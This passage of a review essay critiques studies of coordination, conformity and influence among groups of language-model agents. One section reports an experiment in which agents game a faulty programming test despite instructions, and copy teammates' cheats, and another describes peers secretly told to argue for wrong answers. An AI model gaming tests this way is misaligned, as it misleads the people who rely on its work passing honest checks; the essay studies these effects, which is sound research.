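| Remove each agent's trend over time | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Compare with simulated searchers | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Riedl considers the second correction stricter and infers that only the third prompt led to synergy beyond independent reactions to the feedback. Basing the baseline on the game itself is a good idea, but the simulated searchers all behave identically, while GPT-4.1's guesses vary, and random variation between agents produces the positive score in the coin example. Simulated agents that reacted independently, with as much randomness as the real ones, would be a better baseline. One p-value of 0.025 is also weak evidence when the choice of correction reverses the result.

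### Synergy and success

If synergy helps groups coordinate, groups with more of it should solve the game more often. This is difficult to test because groups stop playing once they succeed, so failing groups have more rounds in which patterns can develop. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. About 23 per cent of groups finished sooner and had no score, so the analysis gave extra weight to similar groups that had one.

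Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl suggests that groups need both a shared aim and different contributions, which is plausible and fits research on human teams. In a mediation analysis, the third prompt raised success by an estimated 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy (interval from about 0 to 7, p = 0.053).

The paper presents this as a marginally significant causal effect, but random assignment supports only part of that claim. Riedl randomly assigned the prompts, but not the level of synergy. Differences in synergy between conditions are therefore effects of the prompts, but another factor, such as lucky first guesses, may have raised both synergy and success in some groups. The third prompt also did not raise the overall success rate.

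### Llama-8B and Qwen3

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Each cell below lists the figures for the plain prompt, personas, and personas with thinking about others, in that order.

| Model | Groups that solved the game | Groups with stable differences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11%, 14%, 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53%, 59%, 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60%, 75%, 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
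| Qwen3 235B | 51%, 71%, 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Personas raised the success rate of all four models, although some of the increases are small enough to be due to chance. Also telling the agents with personas to think about others raised the rate by 2 points for Llama 70B but lowered it for the other three models.

Most Llama 8B groups were stuck alternating between too high and too low, overcorrecting the last error each time. At least 80 per cent of Llama 8B groups still had stable differences between agents, so such differences are not enough for coordination. The combined test for *I*₃ was also highly significant for Llama 8B but not for Qwen3, which solved the game far more often. One likely reason is that the next error is very predictable when a group keeps swinging back and forth. High *I*₃ can therefore indicate that a group is stuck or that its agents are working together.

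Qwen3 agents had a different problem, which was that after feedback that 8 was too low and 9 was too high, they often failed to conclude that the other agents' guesses must have changed. They reread the instructions and repeated the same reasoning without submitting a number. In other cases, an agent realised that the others might be changing their guesses but couldn't decide what to assume about them. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity".

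To get usable runs, Riedl told the Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were re-evaluating more than once. This instruction may have affected the results, since an agent that keeps its number makes the game easier for the others. Qwen3's success rates are therefore not strictly comparable with those of models that were not given it.

### Disputes over redundancy

The equations for two sources contain four unknown parts but only three quantities that can be calculated directly, so an analyst has to define redundancy before calculating the other parts. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best.

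The two-bit copy shows why the choice matters. Suppose two agents are independent, and each one's next guess depends entirely on its own current guess. Each agent's current guess then carries 1 bit about the pair's next guesses, and the two together carry 2. The natural description is that each agent has 1 bit of unique information. But Williams and Beer's original measure assigns the pair 1 bit of redundancy, which leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy.

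The two-bit copy has the same form as the pairwise test, which uses two agents' current guesses to predict both of their next guesses. Riedl's main analysis uses the Williams–Beer measure, and a robustness check uses a measure that sets redundancy to the smaller of the amounts of information that each agent provides on its own. In the two-bit copy, that smaller amount is also 1 bit, so both measures would give positive synergy for unrelated agents.

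A shuffle can correct for false synergy if it preserves each agent's own sequence, because the false synergy then appears in the shuffled data too. The shuffle described in the main text would preserve these sequences, but the one in the appendix would remove much of the false synergy from the baseline. If Riedl used the appendix's shuffle, some of the significant pairwise results may only show that agents' guesses depend on their own previous guesses, as they must in binary search. The whole-group and triplet tests avoid this dispute because they use only mutual information.

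A better definition may not solve the problem. In *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove that three natural requirements cannot all hold: the parts are never negative, relabelling the outcomes changes nothing, and the information about a target with two components equals the information about the first plus the additional information about the second. With three or more sources, the parts also do not add up to the total under some common assumptions (*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts*, 2025).

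Despite these objections, Riedl's experiment still supports narrower conclusions. Agents can often solve the game without messages. GPT-4.1 agents' guesses also have more structure over time than shuffled guesses. Personas make agents differ more consistently, and the third prompt makes their guesses more informative about the group's next error. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused these last two changes. The evidence that synergy between agents produced the successes is much weaker.

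### Whether claims of emergence need information decomposition

Researchers often call a group's behaviour emergent when the whole seems more than the sum of its parts. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that such claims need a common standard. They propose calling behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

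The main argument for decomposition is that people use "synergy" for several things, including a group outscoring its members, interactions between parts of a neural network, and people improving with AI help. Without a shared definition, nobody can compare these claims or properly dispute them. Decomposition also distinguishes groups in which every agent does the same thing from groups in which the agents' contributions complement each other, though both can look well integrated.

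Riedl and Rosas accept the objection that the full calculation needs a lot of data and that simpler measures often work. They do not ask researchers to abandon other methods, and they see decomposition mainly as a way to understand what the simpler measures capture.

A bigger problem with the proposal is that synergy can arise without coordination. Riedl and Rosas calculate 0.31 bits of synergy for two independent coin flips and an outcome that occurs only if both land heads. This synergy comes from the rule that combines the flips. A task that requires several contributions can therefore produce synergy however the agents behave. Agents that have never been in contact may also behave alike because they acquired the same habits in training.

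Their reporting guidelines are more useful than the definition. They ask researchers to state what counts as a part, which outcome and timescale they chose, and how they defined redundancy, and to check that their software gives the right answers for known cases such as XOR and the two-bit copy. They warn that a negative whole-group score is inconclusive. A positive score may also be weak evidence of synergy if the agents' separate contributions are close to zero, because it then reflects only how predictable the group error is. They also recommend a second measure of redundancy that can give a different result from the first. The two measures in Riedl's experiment give the same result for the two-bit copy, so comparing them cannot reveal an error in that case.

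### Changing the behaviour directly

Simpler measures of behaviour in the same game give clearer results. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with the human groups from 2011. Groups of 2 to 17 players had 15 rounds per game. They heard the direction of the error in every game and its size in half of the games. The models below wrote out their reasoning before guessing.

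| Feedback | Players | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 2–3 | 86% | 100% | 96% |
| Direction only | 4–7 | 48% | 100% | 76% |
| Direction only | 10–17 | 35% | 45% | 15% |
| Direction and size | 2–3 | 98% | 98% | 48% |
| Direction and size | 4–7 | 64% | 80% | 4% |
| Direction and size | 10–17 | 50% | 30% | 5% |

Feedback that included the size of the error helped people at every group size but badly hurt Llama 3.3. An agent told "too low by 12" may try to correct the whole error itself. If three agents each add 12, the sum becomes 24 too high. If each then subtracts 24, it becomes 48 too low. Consistent with this, Maini and colleagues found that groups of models usually overreacted, while people underreacted.

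DeepSeek-V3 did better than people in several conditions, so these results do not show that language models coordinate worse in general. The human baseline is also uncertain. For small groups that were told only the direction, Maini and colleagues report a human average of 9.29 rounds, but Roberts and Goldstone reported 6.78 from the same experiment, which is about the same as DeepSeek-V3's 6.72.

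The models differed from people more consistently in how often they changed their guesses. When players learned the size of the error, 4 per cent of people in small groups, 12 per cent in medium groups and 19 per cent in large groups kept the same number for an entire game. No model player did. When some players keep their number, fewer players have to adjust to each other. Roberts and Goldstone likewise found that large human groups solved the game faster when their members differed more in how strongly they reacted. People also improved over successive games, while most models barely did.

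Asking agents to take different roles did not reliably help. Maini and colleagues told agents in small groups to develop a consistent role different from the others' and to react less if the others seemed to be overreacting. They also gave the agents the previous sum. The groups took longer than with the ordinary prompt in five of the six comparisons. Mixing different models in a group made the guesses more varied but did not improve performance.

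Maini and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewarding it for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason, and saved copies as training progressed. The original model almost never kept its guess, and the last copy almost always did. Groups made from the copies in between often solved the most games, and in the fewest rounds. Each average covers only 15 games, so the best rate of keeping a guess is uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because a group tends to overshoot if everyone changes their guess and cannot correct an error if nobody does.

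## Separating influence from shared training

In the supplier example, four copies of one model might all vote for Cedar because of influence, meaning that what one agent said or did changed another's behaviour, or because training gave them the same preference. The messages may not show which, since agents that already agree tend to say so. Annotators may label agreement as premature consensus when it existed before the debate began.

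### The reflection problem

Economists who study peer effects face the same difficulty. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, observes that members of a group tend to behave alike. They may be responding to one another's behaviour, or they may be similar people in similar conditions. Manski named the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem, after a person and their image in a mirror. Someone who knew nothing about mirrors would see the two move together but couldn't tell which one caused the other to move.

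A small calculation shows why more data may not help. Suppose an agent's answer *y* depends on the group's average answer *ȳ* and on its model's own leaning *z*:

*y* = *bȳ* + *cz*

If all the agents are copies, they share the same *z*, and the group settles at *ȳ* = *cz*/(1 − *b*). This equals 2*z* both for a group with influence (*b* = 0.5, *c* = 1) and for one without (*b* = 0, *c* = 2), so we can't tell the two groups apart, however many runs we do.

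Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that the effect of a group's behaviour on its members can't be recovered if the attributes that define the group are either functionally dependent on the variables that directly affect behaviour or statistically independent of them. Copies of one model are an example of dependence, because the model both defines the group and shapes every answer. If every group is instead a large random mix of models, the attributes and variables are independent, and average behaviour differs too little between groups to estimate the effect.

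Influence is even harder to identify when individuals choose their contacts. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that, without strong assumptions, observational data on social networks can't separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of two students, Pat and Lee, who become friends because both were recently injured. Their injuries also change their weight, so one friend's weight seems to affect the other's. Agents on Moltbook also choose whom to answer, and agents with the same prompt share an environment as well as their training.

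Shalizi and Thomas show that asymmetries in who follows whom don't identify causes either, so an analyst can't establish influence just by finding that agent 2 follows agent 1 more closely than agent 1 follows agent 2. They also describe how simple imitation can make people's choices correlate with lasting traits that have no bearing on those choices. An analyst could therefore also mistake influence for shared training.

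### Changing what an agent hears at random

Experimenters can separate influence from shared training by deciding at random what each agent hears. Suppose an experimenter gives 200 copies of agent 2 the same private note and tosses a coin for each copy to decide whether agent 1 recommends Cedar or Birch. If 90 per cent of the copies that hear "Cedar" vote for Cedar, and 60 per cent of those that hear "Birch" still vote for Cedar, then hearing "Cedar" instead of "Birch" raised the vote for Cedar by 30 percentage points. Training can't explain that difference because all the copies share it. Most copies chose Cedar even after hearing "Birch", so much of the agreement in an ordinary run would have come from their own leaning. Shuffle tests can't replace this experiment because they only rearrange what agents have already done.

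Sending an agent a random message can show that the text changed its answer, but not that the agent was responding to a peer. Hu and Qu separated these two effects by removing the speaker in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026). They asked six open models a question, inserted six lines of text, and asked again. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models then abandoned.

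| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| A wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from "Person 1" to "Person 6" | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named peers in conversational language | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

The expert panel added only 13 points to the effect of the bare assertion, and the plain "Person" labels reduced that effect. Presenting the wrong answer as a retrieved reference had about the same effect (80.4 per cent) as the panel. A researcher who compared the panel only with the request to double-check would therefore overestimate social pressure, attributing a difference of 69 points to it.

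Even when the six lines repeated the correct answer without a speaker, the models abandoned it 25.7 per cent of the time, so some of the 66.5 per cent reflects unstable second answers rather than persuasion. The models were small (1.5 to 9 billion parameters), and Hu and Qu read their answers directly without letting them reason first. The effect of a bare assertion may be much smaller for stronger models, but any study of conformity can easily include this control.

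### The coupling gain

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measures how strongly one agent's opinion depends on another's. The agent has an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, sees a neighbour's opinion, which Yang varies from trial to trial, and then updates its own. Yang fits a line to the agent's updated opinions plotted against the neighbour's stated ones. The slope, called the coupling gain, is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it fully adopts the neighbour's view.

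The gain ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro across five models. Changing the neighbour's opinion from 20 to 80 raises DeepSeek's next opinion by about 26 points and Claude's by 9. These figures measure a causal effect because Yang sets the neighbour's opinion. They barely changed when Yang reworded the prompt.

The effect may not be social, however. When Yang replaced the neighbour with an impersonal number, DeepSeek's gain went from 0.47 to 0.50 and Claude's from 0.11 to 0.09. Yang therefore treats the gain as a response to evidence of any kind, which fits Hu and Qu's results.

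### Starting groups from different opinions

Yang's other test applies to whole groups. The experimenter starts groups at different average opinions, lets them discuss, and regresses the final average on the starting one. If the model's prior pulls the group towards a fixed answer, then

final mean = (1 − *κ*) × starting mean + *κ* × prior

where *κ* is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The slope of the regression is 1 − *κ*.

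Suppose the question is what percentage of the Earth's surface is water, the model's prior is 71, and the pull is 0.5. A group that starts at 20 ends at 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 71 = 45.5, and one that starts at 90 ends at 80.5. The starting points are 70 apart and the end points are 35 apart, so the slope is 0.5. A slope of 0 would mean every group returns to the prior.

The pull over a whole discussion is larger than the pull in each round. Yang derives the total pull as *κ* = *η*/(1 − *γ*), where *η* is the pull per round and *γ* is the coupling gain. In the example, a pull of 0.3 per round and a gain of 0.4 give a total pull of 0.5. For a given pull per round, the prior has a larger effect when models give more weight to their neighbours, because the same prior is pulling the neighbours too. Influence and shared training can therefore reinforce each other.

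These are the slopes for three facts, with the models' priors in brackets.

| Model | Water on Earth's surface (71) | Water in the body (60) | Oxygen in air (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Qwen groups always returned to the prior. Gemini groups stayed near their starting average even when it was wrong. DeepSeek groups did the same except on the oxygen question, where the prior had more effect. Yang chose facts with answers well inside the scale because the end of the scale might have stopped a group that finished near 0.

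The four models tested stayed close to their starting averages on debatable claims, such as those about remote work and nuclear power. On the claim that the Earth is flat, the average fell by about 46 points in Claude and GPT-5.5 groups, by 18 in DeepSeek groups, and hardly at all in Gemini groups. Yang uses these results to reinterpret a 2023 study in which Chuang and colleagues attributed consensus among agents to a general bias towards accuracy. In Yang's data, that explanation holds only for some models and only for settled facts.

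A slope near 1, which Yang describes as genuine averaging, is evidence of influence only if the spread of opinions also shrinks. Agents that ignored one another and never changed their opinions would produce a slope of exactly 1. A slope of 0 is also ambiguous, because each agent might recall the answer independently or one might remind the others. Testing a lone agent that starts from the same wrong opinion would help to distinguish these explanations.

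### Why one neighbour didn't predict a group

Yang found that a model strongly influenced by one neighbour did not reach consensus in a group. For this test, six agents discussed a question in ordinary language. Yang separately measured how much a group of peers, also writing in ordinary language, could influence one agent.

| Model | Gain with one neighbour giving a number | Pull of a group writing text | Final spread of opinions |
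|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models with the lowest gains were the only ones whose groups agreed. The pull of a group predicted the outcome much better, with a correlation of −0.70 with the final spread across 16 models.

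Yang concludes that agents don't simply add up the influence of their neighbours. But the comparison changes both the number of neighbours and the format of their opinions. When a single neighbour gave an argument instead of a number, GPT-5.5's gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell from 0.43 to 0.27, so changing the format alone reversed their order. When neighbours gave numbers, five of them moved Claude and GPT-5.5 about three times as much as one did. The format may therefore explain much of why influence didn't simply add up. Either way, researchers should measure influence in the kind of conversation they want to explain.

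These experiments are small. Yang ran each group discussion five times per model and each fact test three times, with groups of six to ten agents. The link between low individual gain and high group pull is only suggestive (p = 0.07).

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that language models had strong priors even on debatable topics. They put 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks for 80 rounds and compared the results with the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. The agents usually reached consensus, but the DeGroot model predicted their final position (for, neutral or against) only 32 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. Groups drifted against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most members began on the other side. The network did predict how quickly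 they converged. An analyst who looked only at the speed would see strong evidence of social influence, although the agents' shared leanings largely determined where they ended up.

Giving agents private evidence that isn't in their training data reduces this problem. In *Non-Bayesian Social Learning for Modeling Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, Firsova, Khammassi and colleagues had agents identify a film from randomly drawn descriptive tags while exchanging beliefs with their neighbours. The agents' beliefs closely followed a model that combines each agent's own evidence with its neighbours' beliefs. However, the right answer was *Pulp Fiction* in both experiments, so a preference for that film would also have helped agents reach it. Changing the film and adding agents that never hear from neighbours would strengthen the test.

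### Conventions in naming games

The best-known dispute about influence and training concerns a naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if they matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent could see its last five interactions, but its prompt didn't mention a population. With three of the four models, the whole population was using one letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2 took longer.

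A preference that agents shared before interacting explains some of the results. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which most of them had chosen before any interaction. When the options were ten letters that excluded A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant initial preference, yet their populations settled on some letters more often than others. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

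They traced it to how agents respond to their memories. In a game with the letters M and Q, an agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, then Q when its partner chose M, chose M next with a probability of 0.85. An agent with the mirror-image history chose Q next with a probability of only 0.45. This was the most extreme case, but such asymmetries can tip a whole population towards one letter as the game goes on.

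Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may be reproducing research they saw in training. They showed 14 models the game's rules and asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, and many predicted convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the code deletes an agent's other options after a match, which makes repetition trivial.

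In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original team points out that every model it asked answered that it was playing against one opponent. If agents followed the models' own advice and stuck to their first successful letter, the population would not agree, because different pairs match on different letters. The team also notes that small groups of agents committed to another letter could overturn an established convention, and that Llama 3.1 populations sometimes switched without any such group. A memorised script for reaching consensus wouldn't predict either of these results. The reply defends the deletion rule as standard for naming games. In the team's later study, agents keep their last five interactions with nothing deleted after a match, and populations still usually converge.

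Random pairing and the experiments with committed agents are good evidence that interacting changes what agents choose. Knowing the game from training might explain why agents try to match, but not which letter wins. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger against the claim that agents form conventions as people do, because agents that imitate published accounts of people would behave the same way. Barrie and Törnberg suggest testing models on a completely new game, but admit that designing one that is also of research interest would be hard.

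### Group size and collective bias

Agents in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) chose between two words and remembered up to five interactions, so an agent could have 1,365 different memories. The team recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word for every possible memory. They then simulated populations from these probabilities, without calling the models again, and checked the simulations against direct runs.

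Interaction could strengthen a model's initial preference, reverse it, or create one where there was none. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", all four models had similar initial preferences, but Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama populations on "his".

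Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100, and practically all with 1,000. In a very large population chance averages out, and the share *xₖ* of agents with memory *k* changes according to

d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢxⱼPₖ*(*i*, *j*)

where *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*.

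Those probabilities all come from single models, so collective bias depends on training. Training determines how an agent responds to each history, and the interactions determine which histories it has. Comparing a group's choice with what its members choose alone can be misleading, because a large group that picks the same word every time may appear to have a shared preference that none of its members had at the start. These results are for copies of one model in groups where any two can interact, and mixed groups or sparse networks may behave differently.

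### The PIMMUR principles

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) turns such concerns into six requirements for studies that use groups of agents to learn about human society. It applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers.

| Principle | Requirement | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what others do, not to totals supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
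| Memory | Agents keep and update their own memories | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Instructions don't dictate the behaviour under study | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data about people, not only with idealised models | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six criteria. When six recent models read the studies' instructions, they correctly inferred the purpose 65.2 per cent of the time. An agent that can name an experiment when asked may not use this knowledge while taking part, so these figures show how often recognition could be a problem, not how often it changes results.

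The team also repeated five experiments after correcting their designs. In one, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias. Removing that instruction lowered the share of agents that believed a fake news story from 56 to 33 per cent. In another, groups of three formed "balanced" patterns of friends and enemies 61 per cent of the time when the prompt listed everyone's relationships, and 34 per cent when agents had to infer them from conversation. This change made the experiment's purpose harder to recognise but also gave agents less information, so recognition may not explain the whole drop.

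These five cases don't fully support the paper's conclusion that reported group behaviour often vanishes or reverses under its principles. Belief in the fake story fell but didn't disappear, and in another experiment the networks that agents formed had statistically indistinguishable shapes in the old and new versions.

The interaction principle also conflicts with the best way to identify influence. Yang and Hu and Qu wrote the peers' statements themselves, which let them attribute changes to those statements but meant that their agents weren't really interacting. Live groups are more realistic, but each agent's messages depend on everyone else's. Researchers therefore need controlled messages to identify causes, and then live groups to test whether those causes matter in practice.

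### Misleading peers

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads five peers' answers and their reasons before answering a question. Some peers have secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two misleading peers, but accuracy collapsed when a majority of three were misleading. When all five were, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly less than 10 per cent of the time.

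The number of peers is fixed at five, so each extra misleading peer replaces an honest one, and the design measures the effect of changing the group's composition rather than of adding a wrong opinion. Following a majority is also often sensible when the agent has no reason to suspect its peers. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) calculates its conformity rate only on questions that the model first answered correctly by itself, so that the rate counts only cases in which peers led the model away from an answer it could reach alone.

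Ko and colleagues tested perceived expertise by having different models write the misleading arguments. Arguments from Qwen2.5 14B misled the agent more than those from Qwen2.5 7B, and GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4o mini. The agent saw the arguments but no statement of expertise, so the experiment shows that stronger models write more persuasive arguments, not that the agent deferred to an expert. Qwen agents were also sometimes more vulnerable to arguments from Qwen2.5 14B than from GPT-4o, which may mean that models are more easily persuaded by text like their own.

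Ko and colleagues tested for a dominant speaker by having one misleading peer write between one sentence and three paragraphs. Accuracy usually fell as the argument got longer. On questions about social bias, the longest arguments lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by about 3 to 4 percentage points. They lowered the 14B model's accuracy by about 10 points on versions of the questions that included enough context to settle the answer. Longer arguments can also contain more reasons, so padding a short argument with irrelevant text would better test whether length alone matters.

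Studies that state a speaker's status disagree about how much it matters. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), conformity averaged between 80 and 88 per cent whether a norm came from a casual remark by a few people or an order from an executive. Conformity to weak sources was already so high that authority could not have increased it much. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that agents conformed more to a speaker who was endorsed by peers or described as influential.

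### The spread of cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on cheating, with 20,111 agents, using both controlled messages and live groups. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. Agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6-luna.

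Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In live teams, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was empty, so they couldn't have been copying anyone. Vaid traced the higher rate to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without this control, the difference between 7 and 33 per cent would have looked like an effect of being in a team.

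In other experiments, Vaid planted cheats in the record. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The agents in each row share the same model and instructions, so the planted cheats caused the differences. A further experiment changed only the record's description of a cheat. Adding that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid infers that agents treat acceptance as permission. But most agents copied even cheats labelled as rejected, which suggests that they also used the record as a source of working code.

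Little of this effect seems to depend on having a teammate. In an experiment with single agents, showing agents a working cheat without naming an author raised the number that cheated from 4 to 12 out of 60. Attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no further difference. In a different set-up, though, all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it was presented as their own earlier attempt.

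To study how cheating spreads, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each, one planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The other 191 were live agents that saw six neighbours' previous submissions, without labels. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

That contrast is weaker evidence than the planted records, because most of the exposure to cheating arose within the networks and wasn't randomly assigned. The round-by-round figures also suggest that it overstates the effect of neighbours. In networks without warnings, 11 per cent of live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, or about 21 in each network. Only six agents in each network had the planted cheater as a neighbour, so at least 15 of the 21 cheated without having seen a cheat. Those 15 are about 8 per cent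 of the agents without a cheating neighbour. The overall figure of 2 per cent is probably lower because it includes a second problem, on which none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Vaid noticed this early cheating and tested a possible cause. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 per cent cheated, compared with none of those with an empty record. Agents may have cheated partly because they saw honest code fail, and not only because they saw others cheat. Cheating did rise to 30 per cent over the next three rounds, which is consistent with spread between neighbours. An experimenter could measure that spread more directly by planting cheaters at random in some networks and only honest agents in others, then comparing agents in the same positions.

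Warnings give better evidence of influence within the live networks, because the experimenter controlled whether honest agents posted them. After three rounds, 12 per cent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings about the faulty test, compared with 30 per cent in networks without them. In smaller tests, a warning was much less effective when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted. Agents given the same warning copied an accepted cheat 82 per cent of the time and an unlabelled one 20 per cent of the time.

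Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it saw the same record that led nearly every GPT-5.6-luna agent to cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. How far a behaviour spreads therefore depends on the models' training as well as on what they see. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's resistance in one experiment may not carry over to other versions or tasks.

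## Deciding what behaviour shows about reasoning

An experimenter who controls what an agent hears can show that a message changed its vote, but not how the message led to the vote. Suppose an agent in a game of Werewolf votes against player 3, who has contradicted an earlier claim and already has two votes against them. The agent may have inferred from the contradiction that player 3 is a werewolf. Or it may have copied an earlier voter, been biased towards a particular seat number, or voted against its own belief to avoid standing out. Replaying the vote with one thing changed helps distinguish these explanations.

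| Explanation | Change to the game | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from evidence | Player 5 makes the contradictory claim instead | The vote moves to player 5 |
| Copying an earlier voter | Hide the earlier votes | Votes against player 3 become less common |
| Bias towards a seat or label | Swap the names of players 3 and 5 throughout | The vote stays with the name "player 3", whoever has it |
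| Strategic vote | Ask the agent privately who is most likely to be a werewolf | The agent names somebody else |

More than one explanation can be right. Suppose the agent votes against player 3, who made the contradictory claim, in 80 of 100 replays of the original game. After the names are swapped, it votes against the same player, now called player 5, in 55 replays and against the new player 3 in 30. Both the contradictory claim and the name "player 3" affect its vote.

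Hiding the earlier votes also removes evidence, because a sensible player learns from how others vote. A cleaner test would leave the votes visible and tell the agent that they were chosen at random. An agent that reasons from evidence should then ignore them, while one that copies may still follow them. The private report may also be wrong about what caused the vote.

### Mind-reading and behaviour-reading

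Even a vote that follows the evidence may involve no thought about player 3's mind. The agent might infer that player 3 is lying to protect a partner, or it might apply a rule that players who contradict themselves are usually werewolves. Researchers who study animals face the same difficulty. Roche, in *Povinelli's Problem and Introspection*, describes two hypotheses about how an animal predicts what another will do. On the mind-reading hypothesis, it observes the other's behaviour and surroundings, attributes a mental state, and predicts what someone in that state would do. On the matching behaviour-reading hypothesis, it predicts the behaviour directly from the same observations. A child who expects her dog to run after a bone may think that the dog sees it, or may just have learned that dogs run after bones when their eyes are open and nothing is in the way.

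In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) apply this argument to experiments by Hare, Call and Tomasello, in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The low-ranking animal approached the food more often when the dominant one had not seen where it was put. It may have understood that its rival didn't know where the food was, or it may have followed the rule that a dominant chimpanzee goes after food if it was present and facing the food when someone hid it. In a further control, the experimenters replaced the dominant chimpanzee that had watched with one that hadn't. The same rule covers that case if the low-ranking animal keeps track of which chimpanzee was present.

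Povinelli and Vonk argue that more controls of this kind don't help, because anyone who infers a mental state from behaviour must first notice the behaviour. They propose a test in which the animal has to draw on its own experience. A chimpanzee learns that it can see through a blue bucket placed over its head but not through a red one. It then sees people wearing the buckets for the first time, one in the blue and one in the red. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be relying on how people in such buckets have behaved before.

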